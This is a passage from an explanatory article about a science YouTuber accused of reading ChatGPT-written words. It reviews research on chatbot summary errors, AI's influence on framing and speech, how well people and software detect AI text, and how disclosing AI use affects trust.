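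Current models also sometimes wrongly report that earlier work has answered a new research question. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested six systems from OpenAI and Anthropic by asking whether anyone had already studied each of 40 problems. The problems came from newly accepted conference papers that the models had not seen, so the right answer was no. In ordinary answers, the models described other papers as having nearly or fully answered the question 43 times, and 34 of those descriptions were wrong.

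For example, one problem was whether a model can use a few of a person's past decisions to predict what personal information they will share. GPT-6 Sol answered "Yes—substantially" and cited a paper that had tested other privacy settings and used far more of each person's history. Nobody had tested the question itself, but a communicator who trusted that answer would tell viewers that scientists had largely settled it.

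When Zyskind asked the models to check the cited papers separately, with the full text where it was available, they rejected 31 of their 34 wrong descriptions. GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of the problems to be unstudied when it had to answer yes or no, but said so clearly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. Across 22 models, the more capable ones judged more accurately but also had a wider gap between their judgements and their ordinary answers. AI models labelled the answers, and the 40 problems all come from research on language models, so the exact rates may not hold in astronomy. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that the next version of ChatGPT will fix the trouble with summaries as earlier updates fixed the references.

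For a year from December 2023, the press team of the journal *Science* had ChatGPT Plus summarise papers that the team's writers had already covered. The tool wrote three versions for each paper, and the writer who had covered it scored them from one to five (*Why Science’s press team won’t be using AI to write releases*, The Last Word on Nothing). Eisenstadt (2025), in *Can ChatGPT help science writers*, concluded that ChatGPT Plus did not meet the team's standards.

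The writers were hardly neutral judges, since they knew which summaries came from ChatGPT and were comparing them with their own. Eisenstadt defends using them, arguing that only someone who has read the paper will notice when a summary leaves out the sample size or doesn't say that the subjects were mice. But even someone without a neutral judge's distance could see the error in one of her examples, in which a paper had found a correlation between higher body mass index in childhood and schizophrenia, and ChatGPT's headline claimed causation: "Childhood obesity increases schizophrenia risk, new study finds." ChatGPT did better with review articles, in which a human had already interpreted the findings. This suggests that a generalist using a chatbot could usefully start with reviews, though the result is at least two model generations old.

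Some evidence favors chatbots. In ASBMB's *Can AI help people trust scientists?*, a researcher describes experiments in which members of the public understood papers better from GPT-4's summaries than from the scientists' own. GPT-4 used more common words, such as "job" instead of "occupation". Schellmann's team found that three of four chatbots wrote better 200-word summaries of council meetings than people did, and made up almost nothing. But the chatbots' 500-word summaries contained only about half the facts in the human versions.

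These results don't contradict Peters and Chin-Yee. "This drug is safe and works" is easier to understand than a sentence that mentions two doses and a placebo. Viewers who score well on a test about a clear summary may have learned a claim that the scientists never made.

### Framing the subject

A communicator can open every paper on a chatbot's list, correct every summary, and still make the video that the chatbot's first answer suggested. Green complained about this influence on the work. He did not claim that ChatGPT had given him false information.

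Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun tested something close to his complaint in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025). In seven experiments, 10,462 participants learned about a topic from either an LLM or ordinary web search and then wrote advice about it for a friend. The LLM users felt they had learned less deeply, cared less about their advice, and wrote shorter and less original advice. According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), 1,501 people who did not know where the advice came from found the LLM users' advice less helpful and less trustworthy.

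Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow* reports that the difference remained when both groups received identical facts, so the chatbot giving people less information does not fully explain it. The difference also remained when Melumad and Yun added live web links to the summaries. They think the loss comes from skipping the work of finding sources and putting them together. Melumad (2025), in *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search*, describes the appeal of asking a question, getting "a polished synthesis" and moving on, which is roughly how Green described his own speed.

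Melumad and Yun had expected people with shallower knowledge to be less invested in the advice they gave, according to PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*. Green had an audience of millions and good reason to care, so the effect on him could have been smaller. But he used chatbots for research week after week, and repeated use may have a larger effect than one session in an experiment.

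Research on students looks more favourable to chatbots. *The calculator analogy* cites four large reviews from 2025 that all found LLMs had generally positive effects on learning, with moderate to large gains in knowledge. One of the four, though, found weaker and more fragile gains in autonomy. Students also have a teacher who sets the question, while a communicator's job is largely to come up with it. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes an experiment in which people doing online research with ChatGPT found it less taxing than those using a search engine, but the search users seemed to engage with the material in more depth.

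Chatbot users don't always see less of the web. In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) studied real browsing and found patterns consistent with more individual exploration among people who used LLMs. Perhaps a quick answer leaves some people curious and with time to look around, whereas Green had filled that time with more videos.

Text suggested by an AI can also change what people think without their noticing. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* reported on an experiment with 2,582 participants, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Participants wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal, and some saw phrases suggested by an AI that the researchers had deliberately biased. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reported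 that these people's views moved towards the AI's position by almost half a point on a five-point scale. Even those who accepted none of the suggestions shifted. About three quarters of those with AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, and warning people about the bias made no difference.

The researchers also had one group read the AI's arguments as a fixed list before writing, to see whether the arguments alone would change people's views, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. The list had less effect than the suggestions that appeared as people wrote. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reported a similar shift in an earlier experiment with 1,506 people writing about whether social media is good for society.

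These results don't apply directly to Green, because nobody had set ChatGPT to push him towards a view of red dwarfs, and he was asking for research before he wrote rather than accepting phrases mid-sentence. But people took on ideas from suggestions they had rejected, and thought the ideas were their own. That finding is still relevant to Green, because it makes it harder to trust anyone's sense, including his, of which parts of a video came from the notes.

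Viewers of a single video would lose little if a chatbot replaced Green's framing with another good one, but the loss is larger if many communicators get the same framing. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) found that language models that had to pick about ten papers from a list of 30 tended to favour the same ones, a pattern it calls a citation monoculture. In a pilot without a limit, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30, and their choices looked no different from chance. Their choices therefore converged when they had to be selective, as anyone making a ten-minute video must be.

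Schellmann's research tools, by contrast, gave very different results about which papers mattered, and the two versions of ChatGPT used for the early-universe project had only seven papers in common. But the titles they did not share were on similar themes, so the greater risk may be that chatbots lead people to approach a subject from the same angle. Two people who ask a chatbot about the early universe might get different reading lists and still both miss the underlying theory that the human expert thought essential.

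*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) found that AI also makes people's wording more similar. Daphne Ippolito, who studies language processing at Carnegie Mellon University, told Scientific American that people who rely heavily on AI for writing "start talking and communicating like the AI", even when what they express is their own.

### What opening the papers repairs

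Looking up each cited paper catches almost every invented citation, and an automatic link checker can do much of that work. Somebody still has to compare the claim with the paper's text, as in the dulaglutide example, to check that the paper supports it. Green's rule against trusting an LLM as a source requires this comparison.

A chatbot can do part of the comparing. In a larger set of Zyskind's questions, made by altering published research questions, three models separately checked their own descriptions of papers. They rejected 120 of 138 wrong descriptions and kept 230 of 245 correct ones. A communicator could do something similar by opening a fresh conversation, attaching the paper and asking whether it shows what the draft claims. At that rate, about one error in eight would still get through, so it is worth having a person check any claim about a drug. Telling the chatbot to be accurate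 beforehand is no substitute for checking afterwards, judging by how ChatGPT-4o responded to that instruction.

Checking a chatbot's references doesn't reveal the papers it left out, so a video can cite real studies, summarize them accurately and still omit the one most specialists would mention first. To find missing studies, a communicator has to look elsewhere, for instance by checking the reference list of a good review article or by asking a scientist, as Raven Baxter does. *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* describes a mixed method in which students use AI to clarify a problem and suggest keywords, then use a search engine to confirm facts and compare sources. This method lets a generalist use the chatbot for what it does best, supplying the terms specialists use, and still choose the sources themselves.

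Reading the papers probably restores some of the depth that Melumad and Yun's participants lost, because readers have to put the sources together themselves. But Green would have seen ChatGPT's description of the subject before he opened the first paper, so he would have been reading to confirm or correct it instead of forming his own first impression.

Mor Naaman, one of the researchers behind the autocomplete experiments, deals with this by writing down his own thoughts before he asks an AI for help. Then, he told Science News, "at least I know that the seed [of the idea] is mine." *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 19 people about writing with AI, suggests that the order matters. Its title refers to writers who respond to a model's suggestions instead of developing their own ideas.

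Green could follow Naaman's example by spending an hour with a subject and writing half a page on what puzzles him about it before he opens ChatGPT. Sometimes his own puzzle would turn out to be dull and the chatbot's suggestion better, but he would be able to tell which idea was his.

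## Can an audience tell that AI wrote the words?

Green's viewers could not tell which of his ideas came from ChatGPT. They could judge only his wording, and four words convinced many of them that AI had written those words. In experiments, people who use chatbots for their own writing can often recognise when a whole article is AI-written, and so can the best software. A single spoken line gives people and software much less evidence, and people who talk to chatbots all day may pick up their phrases and use them in their own sentences.

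### Why the phrase sounded like a chatbot

A telltale phrase is one so common in chatbot output that people take it as a sign that AI wrote the text. A post on slhck.info (2026) lists several from the chatbot Claude, including "It's not X, it's Y" and "Honest caveat", and calls that way of writing "a dead giveaway".

Many human writers share those habits of style. "I appreciate the pushback" is a more specific clue because it implies that somebody has just objected, as chatbot users often do. Green said it in a cutaway, so viewers heard no objection, and his sentence also offered an improved answer, as a chatbot would.

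Green says he was ad-libbing to his guest, which would be another explanation for the line. Pearl describes the line as part of an answer to a pointed question. Someone who thinks of a better answer afterwards, and records it to add to the conversation, might well talk as if the guest were still there.

Plagiarism Today adds that no single hallmark of AI writing can prove that AI wrote a text. The site's writer, for example, has overused parentheses for 30 years, a habit people now treat as a sign of AI.

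### How much four words can prove

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI wrote 5% of 10,000 video scripts, which makes 500 AI scripts and 9,500 human ones. Suppose the phrase appears in 4% of the AI scripts and 0.2% of the human ones, making it 20 times as likely in an AI script. It would then appear in 20 AI scripts and 19 human ones. If a viewer hears the phrase in one of these scripts and knows nothing else about it, the chance that AI wrote it is 20 in 39, or about 51%.

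That is much higher than 5%, but it is still only roughly 50%. Although the phrase is much rarer in human scripts, there are 19 times as many human scripts as AI ones.

People offer this kind of thanks far more often when someone has just objected, so the phrase might appear in 1% of human scripts for episodes in which a guest objects to something the host said. If the figure for AI scripts stays at 4%, the phrase appears in 20 AI scripts and 95 human ones, and the chance that AI wrote a script containing it falls to 17%.

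The guest's objection lowers the figure only if it increases the chance that a person would use the phrase more than it increases the chance that a chatbot would. It seems to do so here, because the viewers' theory was that the chatbot had been thanking its user, who could have complained about a draft whether or not a guest had objected.

The answer also depends on how many scripts AI writes in the first place:

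| Share of scripts written by AI | Chance of AI authorship from the phrase alone | Chance if a guest had just objected |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 4% |
| 5% | 51% | 17% |
| 10% | 69% | 31% |

Nobody seems to know what share of science video scripts AI wrote. *Beyond Detection* (2026) cites estimates that AI wrote over 5% of recent Wikipedia articles and 10% of the 2024 abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, so the invented 5% is at least not absurd. Complexly's rule against using ChatGPT's words supports a lower starting estimate for Green himself, though his admission about generated notes supports a higher one.

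### How well people recognise AI writing

Most people are bad at telling whether AI wrote something. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged AI-written self-presentations and were right 50 to 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In another study, training raised accuracy only to about 55%. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviews 30 studies of AI-generated content, 17 of which raised doubts about whether people could beat chance. The others reported accuracies between 54% and 78%.

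In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), participants could not tell human-written news texts from those of any of six language models. They improved over the first 15 to 20 texts, but after about 30 they became less accurate and answered "fake" more often. Fans who search years of old videos for signs of AI could easily become less accurate and more suspicious too.

*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) is the main exception. Paid participants read English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words, decided whether a person or an AI had written each one, and explained why. Half the articles came from publications such as *Scientific American* and *National Geographic*, and an LLM wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles.

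Four readers who never used LLMs, or used them only for things other than writing, caught 57% of the AI articles in the first batch. They also wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, so they did little better than guessing, yet they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. Five readers who often used LLMs for writing caught 93% and wrongly flagged about 4%. By majority vote, those five misjudged only one of 300 articles across five batches, although nobody had trained them or told them which answers were wrong.

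Five people is a small sample, and the team found them by noticing one excellent reader and then recruiting four more with similar backgrounds. But all four did well too, which would be unlikely if the first had just been lucky.

Individual readers were less dependable. One caught only 17% of the articles by o1-pro, then a new model from OpenAI, and none after the team told the model to avoid typical AI habits. This reader had taken contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, which would be an especially easy mistake to make with a YouTube script. Another wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in one batch. Readers cited vocabulary in 31% of their explanations for such false alarms, typically because a human writer had used a word like "delve" or "crucial".

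These results suggest that some of Green's critics are poorly placed to recognise AI writing. Fans who refuse to use chatbots have had the least practice, and the inexperienced readers in the study didn't know how badly they were doing. The viewers who recognised the phrase had presumably seen it before, but recognising one famous phrase takes much less skill than the five readers had.

A majority vote among viewers wouldn't make a viral accusation reliable either. The five readers judged each article separately, so one reader's mistake had no effect on the others, but most people who watched the clip of Green after it went viral already knew they were supposed to hear AI-written words.

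### How well software recognises it

Software has improved quickly. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer returned to the subject with a larger team, and Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, simply gave ordinary AI models a text and asked who had written it. On a set of 36,427 documents, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of those that AI had written entirely. It wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, also caught 97% and flagged none of the human texts. (One member of the team works for Pangram.)

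Using a chatbot as a detector would not have worked two years earlier. On a smaller sample of the same documents, GPT-4o, from 2024, classified the prose correctly only 55% of the time, while Claude Fable 5.2 reached 94%. A suspicious viewer who subscribes to a good chatbot now has a detector about as accurate as the specialised ones, at least for documents like these, which averaged 751 words.

The team also tested a case closer to what Green admitted, in which people wrote stories in their own words from an AI's ideas. The models had to judge separately who wrote each text and who came up with its ideas. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed the ideas to AI in 98% of these stories, Claude Opus 5.5 in 64%, and Gemini 4 Argon in only 30%.

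In principle, someone could give Fable 5.2 the transcript of a whole video and ask whether the ideas came from a chatbot. The answer would be hard to trust. Unlike a story, whose plot is invented, a video about stars takes most of its content from papers, so two careful people could easily choose the same facts. A transcript of "Ask Hank Anything" would also mix Green's ideas with his guest's.

### From a whole article to one spoken line

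The sentence that caused the controversy has 29 words, only four of which sounded suspicious. Russell and colleagues' readers had hundreds of words to examine and rarely had to rely on one phrase. They used many kinds of clue, such as how quotations sounded, whether the examples always came in threes, and how the article ended. The team explicitly made no claim about other kinds of writing, such as scientific papers or social media posts, let alone speech.

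Even 100 words may be too few for most people to recognize AI writing. SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026) describes an experiment by Minerva Suvanto and three colleagues, who took excerpts of about 100 words from detective novels by Agatha Christie and Dorothy L. Sayers and had GPT-4.1 rewrite each one. They showed 119 people five pairs each and asked which excerpt was AI-written. People answered correctly for 297 of 595 pairs, or 49.9%.

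Simple software got 93 to 98% right on the same kind of excerpt, partly because GPT-4.1 kept replacing "said" with words like "remarked". But the software had trained on thousands of excerpts from the same dozen novels, while the people had 90 seconds and no practice. A detector with that much training on one author's style would be useful for Green's videos, but it would still need more than one sentence of text to judge.

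Detectors usually do worse on short texts. *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025) cut student essays from about 300 words to 50, and every detector it tested became less accurate. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) partly explains why. Some detectors add up evidence word by word, so a short passage gives them less evidence. Scores for human-written texts also vary more when the texts are short, which can lead detectors to wrongly flag more of them as AI-written.

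Some detectors handle short texts much better than others. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), a detector called RADAR flagged 61% of 50-word human texts at a setting meant to flag 1%. Another, Fast-DetectGPT, kept its false alarms at 1% but caught only 32% of the AI texts, down from 72% at full length. A third, Binoculars, performed about the same as it did at full length. The best newer result is in *SnapJudge* (2026), whose detectors caught 88% of AI prose passages under 100 words at a setting that allows one false alarm in 1,000. However, those detectors are for written scientific text, and 29 words is far fewer than 100. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), the human texts that the software wrongly flagged were most often 34 words long.

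Speech also removes some of the evidence. Nobody can hear a curly quotation mark or an unusual dash, and the punctuation in a transcript comes from the person or software that transcribed it. But speech has hesitations and false starts, which might help to show whether Green was reading. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) trained software to separate scripted from spontaneous podcasts by sound, and it agreed with human listeners about 90% of the time. The software used several minutes of each episode, so a cutaway of a few seconds would give it very little to analyze. YouTubers also routinely edit out their stumbles.

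### People who start to talk like chatbots

Yakura and colleagues needed that software to find out whether chatbots have changed the way people talk. ChatGPT may have put "delve" in an article, but when someone says it in unscripted conversation, the word must have entered their own vocabulary.

Researchers collected 824,634 unscripted podcast episodes published between 2017 and April 2026. For each word that ChatGPT favours, they found a mix of other words whose combined use had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and used it to estimate how often the word would have been used without ChatGPT. In science and technology podcasts, the subject area closest to Green's, use of "delve" rose to about 44% above that estimate within a year and a half. They found the same pattern in 360,445 academic talks on YouTube, though many academics speak from prepared notes. They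 found no rise in sports podcasts.

"Delve" later fell to about 15% below the estimate in science and technology podcasts. By then people were mocking it as a chatbot word and newer models used it less, so speakers heard it less and avoided it more. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less attention, stayed elevated. Any list of telltale phrases therefore goes out of date, and the people most likely to keep using a notorious phrase are those who don't know its reputation.

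The same team tested in an experiment whether talking to a chatbot is enough to cause such a change. They had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, for instance "mug" and never "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the participants described new pictures aloud, with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 of the 496 had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words.

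Language researcher Daphne Ippolito told Scientific American that she had seen heavy users of AI start to talk like it "at various levels in academia". She calls the wider trend the "homogenization of language".

Her view fits Green's explanation. He could have made up the line on the spot, as he said, and still have picked up the wording from months of conversations with ChatGPT. Judging by the picture game, he probably wouldn't have noticed.

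Alex Shultz, quoted by Lindsay, complains that Green would then be "emulating" a chatbot. That assumes the phrase belongs to chatbots, but people thanked each other for pushback long before ChatGPT, and chatbots learned to do it from them. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025), another study of unscripted science and technology podcasts, tracks 34 words that chatbots favour, all from formal or academic English. Green's phrase is weaker evidence of a chatbot's influence than a sudden "delve" would be, because it is normal in an ordinary meeting, while those words stand out in casual talk. "Emulating" also suggests a deliberate effort, whereas most people in the experiment had no idea they were copying anything.

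Knowing that Green used ChatGPT heavily therefore has opposing effects on the estimated chance that AI wrote his words. In the earlier example, the phrase appeared in 1% of human scripts when a guest had objected. If heavy chatbot users say it twice as often in scripts they write themselves, the chance of AI authorship falls from 17% to about 10%. But heavy users are presumably also more likely to let AI write for them. If AI writes 10% of their scripts instead of 5%, the chance rises again to 18%, close to the original 17%.

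### A speech in New Brunswick

An audience can sometimes tell from a few words. Partway through a speech, Bill Oliver, a Progressive Conservative member of New Brunswick's legislature, told his colleagues that what followed was a more natural, flowing version of that section. Israel National News' *Canadian politician reads AI prompts during legislative speech* quotes him as saying it would read "like a legislative speech rather than a series of short points". He read out two more such lines before he finished.

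Oliver gave the speech on 9 June, although Plagiarism Today places it only days before Green's episode. The video spread in late July, when Daily Hive's *'Get this fossil out'* (2026) covered it. The words he read out are plainly the chatbot's reply, as Lowering the Bar's *How Many Times Do I Have to Tell You?* recognises, but both news reports describe them as his prompt or instructions to the AI.

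Oliver's line is worth comparing with Green's because both sound like one side of a conversation with a chatbot. A viewer who starts from the invented 5% chance of AI authorship would need words 361 times as likely in an AI script as in a human one to become 95% sure. Oliver's words easily meet that threshold, because it is hard to think of any other reason to tell a legislature that the next section now reads like a speech. Green's words have an obvious human use, and he could have been saying them to a guest.

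Oliver's case also shows how much an audience can miss. According to Lowering the Bar, he spoke for about 30 minutes before the first of these lines. If he had deleted three sentences beforehand, his colleagues would probably never have known that a chatbot had worked on the speech. A science communicator could do the same with a script about red dwarfs, and viewers would still believe that the person on screen understood the subject.

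### A lost book deal

Jerry Falade, a Nigerian doctoral student in chemistry at Southern Methodist University in Dallas, lost a book deal over suspected AI use. He had sold a crime novel, *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*, to Minotaur Books after an auction with 13 other publishers. KERA's *SMU student loses book deal worth over $2 million* (2026) reports that another editor raised concerns about AI midway through the submission process. Falade's agents withdrew the book on 29 July, the day Green's episode came out.

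In an email quoted in Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations* (2026), they told publishers they were "no longer able to authenticate" how the manuscript had developed, but they did not say that AI had written it. His agent, Marc Gerald, said Falade had given conflicting answers about his use of AI. Falade denies that AI wrote any of the book but, like Green, admits using it for research. He asked a model on his own computer about the chemistry of disposing of a body.

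More money than the advance was at stake. Axios cites a Deadline report that any question about AI could make the book, and films based on it, impossible to copyright. A publisher might therefore drop a novel it believes a human wrote if it can't prove it.

The public evidence about the text itself is thin. SmarterArticles reports that the agency ran no detection software because it found Falade's explanation convincing at the time. Falade says that a journalist put the manuscript through a detector without his consent, and that the resulting report listed 18 sentences of the form "not X, but Y" and 46 em dashes. If the novel has 80,000 words, that is about one such sentence every 4,400 words and one em dash every 1,700. Plenty of human novelists would exceed those rates.

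One of Falade's own arguments is no better. He told The Guardian, in remarks quoted by Axios, that it was "difficult to believe" that so many experienced agents and editors would have failed to notice AI writing. The experiments suggest they could easily have missed it, unless some of them use chatbots for their own writing.

Whether Falade lost the deal unjustly depends on whether he is telling the truth, and nothing made public so far settles that. The agency could have learned far more from a proper test of his novel than anyone could from Green's four words, because a good detector would have had much more text to analyze. Falade also says he has time-stamped drafts, notes and dated WhatsApp messages about the book. Those could show how it developed, though someone determined to cheat could produce drafts with a chatbot too. Green's ad-lib left no drafts, so the most he could have done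 was open his notes and ChatGPT history to show that the line wasn't in them.

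## Does disclosure keep or cost trust?

Long before anyone accused Green of reading out ChatGPT's words, he could have told viewers that he used it to research his videos. People generally say they want this kind of disclosure, but in many experiments they trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI. Researchers call this conflict the transparency dilemma. The loss of trust is fairly consistent when people judge a person or an organisation, but much less consistent when they judge a piece of writing.

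### What an admission costs

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, who study trust at the University of Arizona, ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that trust fell significantly in every experiment when someone disclosed using AI. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning of AI use in grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' ads disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

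Schilke and Reimann also tested gentler wording, such as saying that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed its output, but trust still fell. It also fell among people who knew AI well and used it often. The two researchers explain in the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025) that people still expect human effort in writing and thinking, so work looks less legitimate to them once they hear that AI did part of it. Many of Green's fans, who watch him for his own thinking, objected for much the same reason.

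The percentages don't apply directly to Green, because a professor who grades with AI has handed over part of the job itself, while finding papers is only preparation for making a video. The proofreading result suggests that even minor help from AI reduces trust, though perhaps by less than 16%.

The penalty may also be shrinking. Participants in a comparison like this judge someone who admits to using AI against someone who says nothing, and they presumably assume that the silent person worked alone. That assumption becomes less plausible as more people use chatbots. Schilke and Reimann think the penalty could fade as AI becomes more common.

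### Owning up and being found out

In the Arizona research, trust fell most when someone else revealed the AI use, for instance after running a detector. Schilke called this "the worst possible outcome".

In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues tested the timing of disclosure on material closer to Green's. In December 2024 they showed 1,500 American adults four social media posts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, on melanoma, strep throat, antibiotics and hearing loss. The posts were real and, as far as the team knew, made without AI. One group read nothing about AI, a second read that the CDC had not used it, a third that AI had edited the posts, and a fourth that AI had generated them. The last group learned of the supposed AI authorship only after seeing all four posts.

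Participants who learned about the AI at the start found the posts less credible and retained 17% less of the information. Those who learned at the end trusted the CDC even less and thought it less transparent. Their retention was unaffected, but only because they had answered the questions about the information before learning about the AI. The paper's summary describes early disclosure as preserving the agency's credibility, but its introduction reports a drop in the CDC's perceived trustworthiness and expertise. Disclosure probably reduced trust in the CDC in both cases, and more so when it came late.

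Green's case falls between the two. He hadn't told viewers about his research habits, and he admitted to them only once he was under suspicion. But nobody had proof, and he could have denied reading from an AI script and said nothing more. Neither experiment tested a partly voluntary confession like his.

Disclosure doesn't always protect trust, even if exposure does more damage, because many people who keep quiet are never caught. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an admission lowers an audience's trust by 18 points and exposure lowers it by 30. Keeping quiet then loses less trust on average as long as the chance of exposure is below 60%. The chance is surely lower than that for a single cover letter. But if each video carries a 1% chance of exposure, the chance of at least one exposure over 100 videos is about 63%, and Green has made far more than 100.

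This assumes that the audience deducts the 18 points only once, however many videos follow. It also covers only trust. A communicator who keeps quiet because nobody is likely to find out still lets viewers believe something false.

### Labels on articles, blogs and pictures

Experiments on individual texts and images give less consistent results. Toff and Simon studied labels on AI-written news in *Or they could just not use it?*. Keenan, Karachiwalla and colleagues (2026) used blogs that explained research to non-academics in *Man vs. machine*. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* covers arguments about public policy, and *Labeling AI-generated media online* covers posts with AI-generated images.

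| Source | Participants | What carried the label | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toff and Simon | 1,483 people | News articles | Lower trust, but no lower ratings for accuracy or fairness |
| Keenan and colleagues | 366 people in 11 countries | Research blogs | No significant effect on rated quality or on plans to share or re-read |
| *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* | 1,601 Americans | Policy arguments | No significant effect on persuasion, judged accuracy or plans to share |
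| *Labeling AI-generated media online* | Two experiments | Posts with AI images | Belief in the post's main claim down by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations |

A drop of 0.25 standard deviations would move a typical person from the middle of the group to about the 40th percentile, which is noticeable but modest. Pictures may also be a special case, because an AI label on a realistic image gives people reason to think the scene never happened, while a label on an article leaves open whether its facts are right.

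Toff and Simon's participants read articles with a label, a list of the sources the AI had used, both or neither, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) note in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* that the list made up for some of the lost trust. That is encouraging for Green, who has promised to link to his primary sources.

Keenan and colleagues' study of research blogs is the closest match to science communication. Participants read a blog by either a researcher or ChatGPT-4 and were told, truthfully or not, which had written it. Those who read an AI blog but thought a human had written it rated it 5 to 6% lower than a human one. Telling readers truthfully that AI had written it roughly closed the gap. Both results were only weakly significant.

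These readers differed considerably from Green's audience. Over 80% had a master's degree or more, and they followed a food policy institute's work professionally. The AI notice also included a promise that the authors had reviewed the blog and took full responsibility for it. Participants who had never used AI rated human-written blogs half a point lower on a five-point scale if they believed AI had written them. Fans who refuse to use chatbots may well react the same way, but this finding comes from a small subgroup in an already small experiment.

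Licenji and Hoxha (2026), in *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"*, reviewed 47 studies of AI in news. Only ten dealt with disclosure, and five of those gave a usable result on credibility: two found no effect, two found mixed effects and one found an improvement. Three gave a result on trust, and none found a clear fall. This is thin evidence that disclosure is harmless, because the counts give a small experiment as much weight as a large one, and "no effect" can mean a study had too few people to detect one. The review covered only news, so it would have left out both the Arizona experiments and the CDC posts.

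The review helps explain why the results differ so much. Of the 28 studies that compared supposed AI authors with human ones and gave a result on credibility, six favoured the AI and five counted against it. Of 15 results on trust, four were negative and none was positive. Licenji and Hoxha suggest that people can accept the facts in an article while objecting to how it was produced. Green's viewers reacted similarly, since most of the anger in August was about how he worked, not errors in the episode. So the experiments on trust in people are probably a better guide to his situation than the ones on labelled text.

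### How much to tell

Prajod and colleagues also ran an experiment that shows the dilemma within a single group of 40 people. Participants read short news articles that ChatGPT had either lightly edited or largely written. Everyone first read four articles without a notice. After that, some participants saw a one-line notice about AI above each article, while others saw a detailed one listing what AI had done, with a promise of human review and an address for reporting errors.

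Half of the 34 people in the final analysis said they would subscribe to the outlet after reading the articles without a notice. When AI had written most of the text, 6 of the 16 people who saw a one-line notice said they would subscribe, compared with 4 of the 18 who saw a detailed one. One participant explained the reluctance to subscribe to an outlet that relied heavily on AI: "then I can just get the news myself". Even so, 22 of the 34 preferred the detailed notice when they saw both versions.

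These differences would disappear if a few people changed their minds. The detailed notices also described more AI use. For a lightly edited article, the one-line version mentioned only an extra layer of editing, while the detailed version also listed help with structure and suggestions for fact-checking. Participants may have reacted to the additional AI use rather than the additional detail.

The team excluded the other six participants because they had missed or skipped a notice in at least one session, despite instructions to read it. If people miss notices in a laboratory, plenty will miss a policy at the bottom of a YouTube description.

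Fifteen participants proposed a short notice with more detail a click away. Green could easily do this on YouTube by saying one sentence on camera and linking to the rest. The wording would matter, since Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure* reports that people found messages labelled "AI-generated" less credible than those labelled "AI-assisted" or "AI-influenced". "I used ChatGPT to find some of these papers" would be more informative than any of those labels, but judging by the Arizona experiments, it would still lose him some trust.

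### Whether people mind research less than writing

The communicators who spoke to Scientific American were more comfortable with AI behind the scenes than with AI writing for the public. Surveys suggest that the public broadly agrees, but they don't show whether people consider research to be behind the scenes.

The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2025*, based on a survey in six countries, describes a "comfort gap" in which people prefer news led by humans, with AI used for supporting tasks such as editing and translation. They think a larger role for AI will make news cheaper and faster but less transparent and less trustworthy. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) cites survey findings that 19% of people are comfortable with AI-generated news and 30% with a mix of human and AI work.

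A chatbot used for research can influence the choice of subject and angle, which Green said had happened to him. Editing and translation come after those choices have been made. Someone could therefore happily watch a video with AI-translated captions and still object to a chatbot choosing the papers behind it. The survey results support the communicators on writing, but the surveys largely did not test attitudes to using AI for research.

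Green's new rules don't quite match the public's preferences either. He won't use an LLM to edit or outline, although almost all of Prajod and colleagues' participants were fine with AI rephrasing or structuring a news article. He still lets himself use one to find papers. His rules may suit his audience better than they would suit newspaper readers, since many of his fans care most about whether the ideas and words are his.

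Pew Research Center (2026) found that about four in ten American adults look things up with a chatbot, though only 13% get news that way. In the six countries the Reuters Institute surveyed, the share of people using AI to get information at least weekly rose from 11% to 24% in a year.

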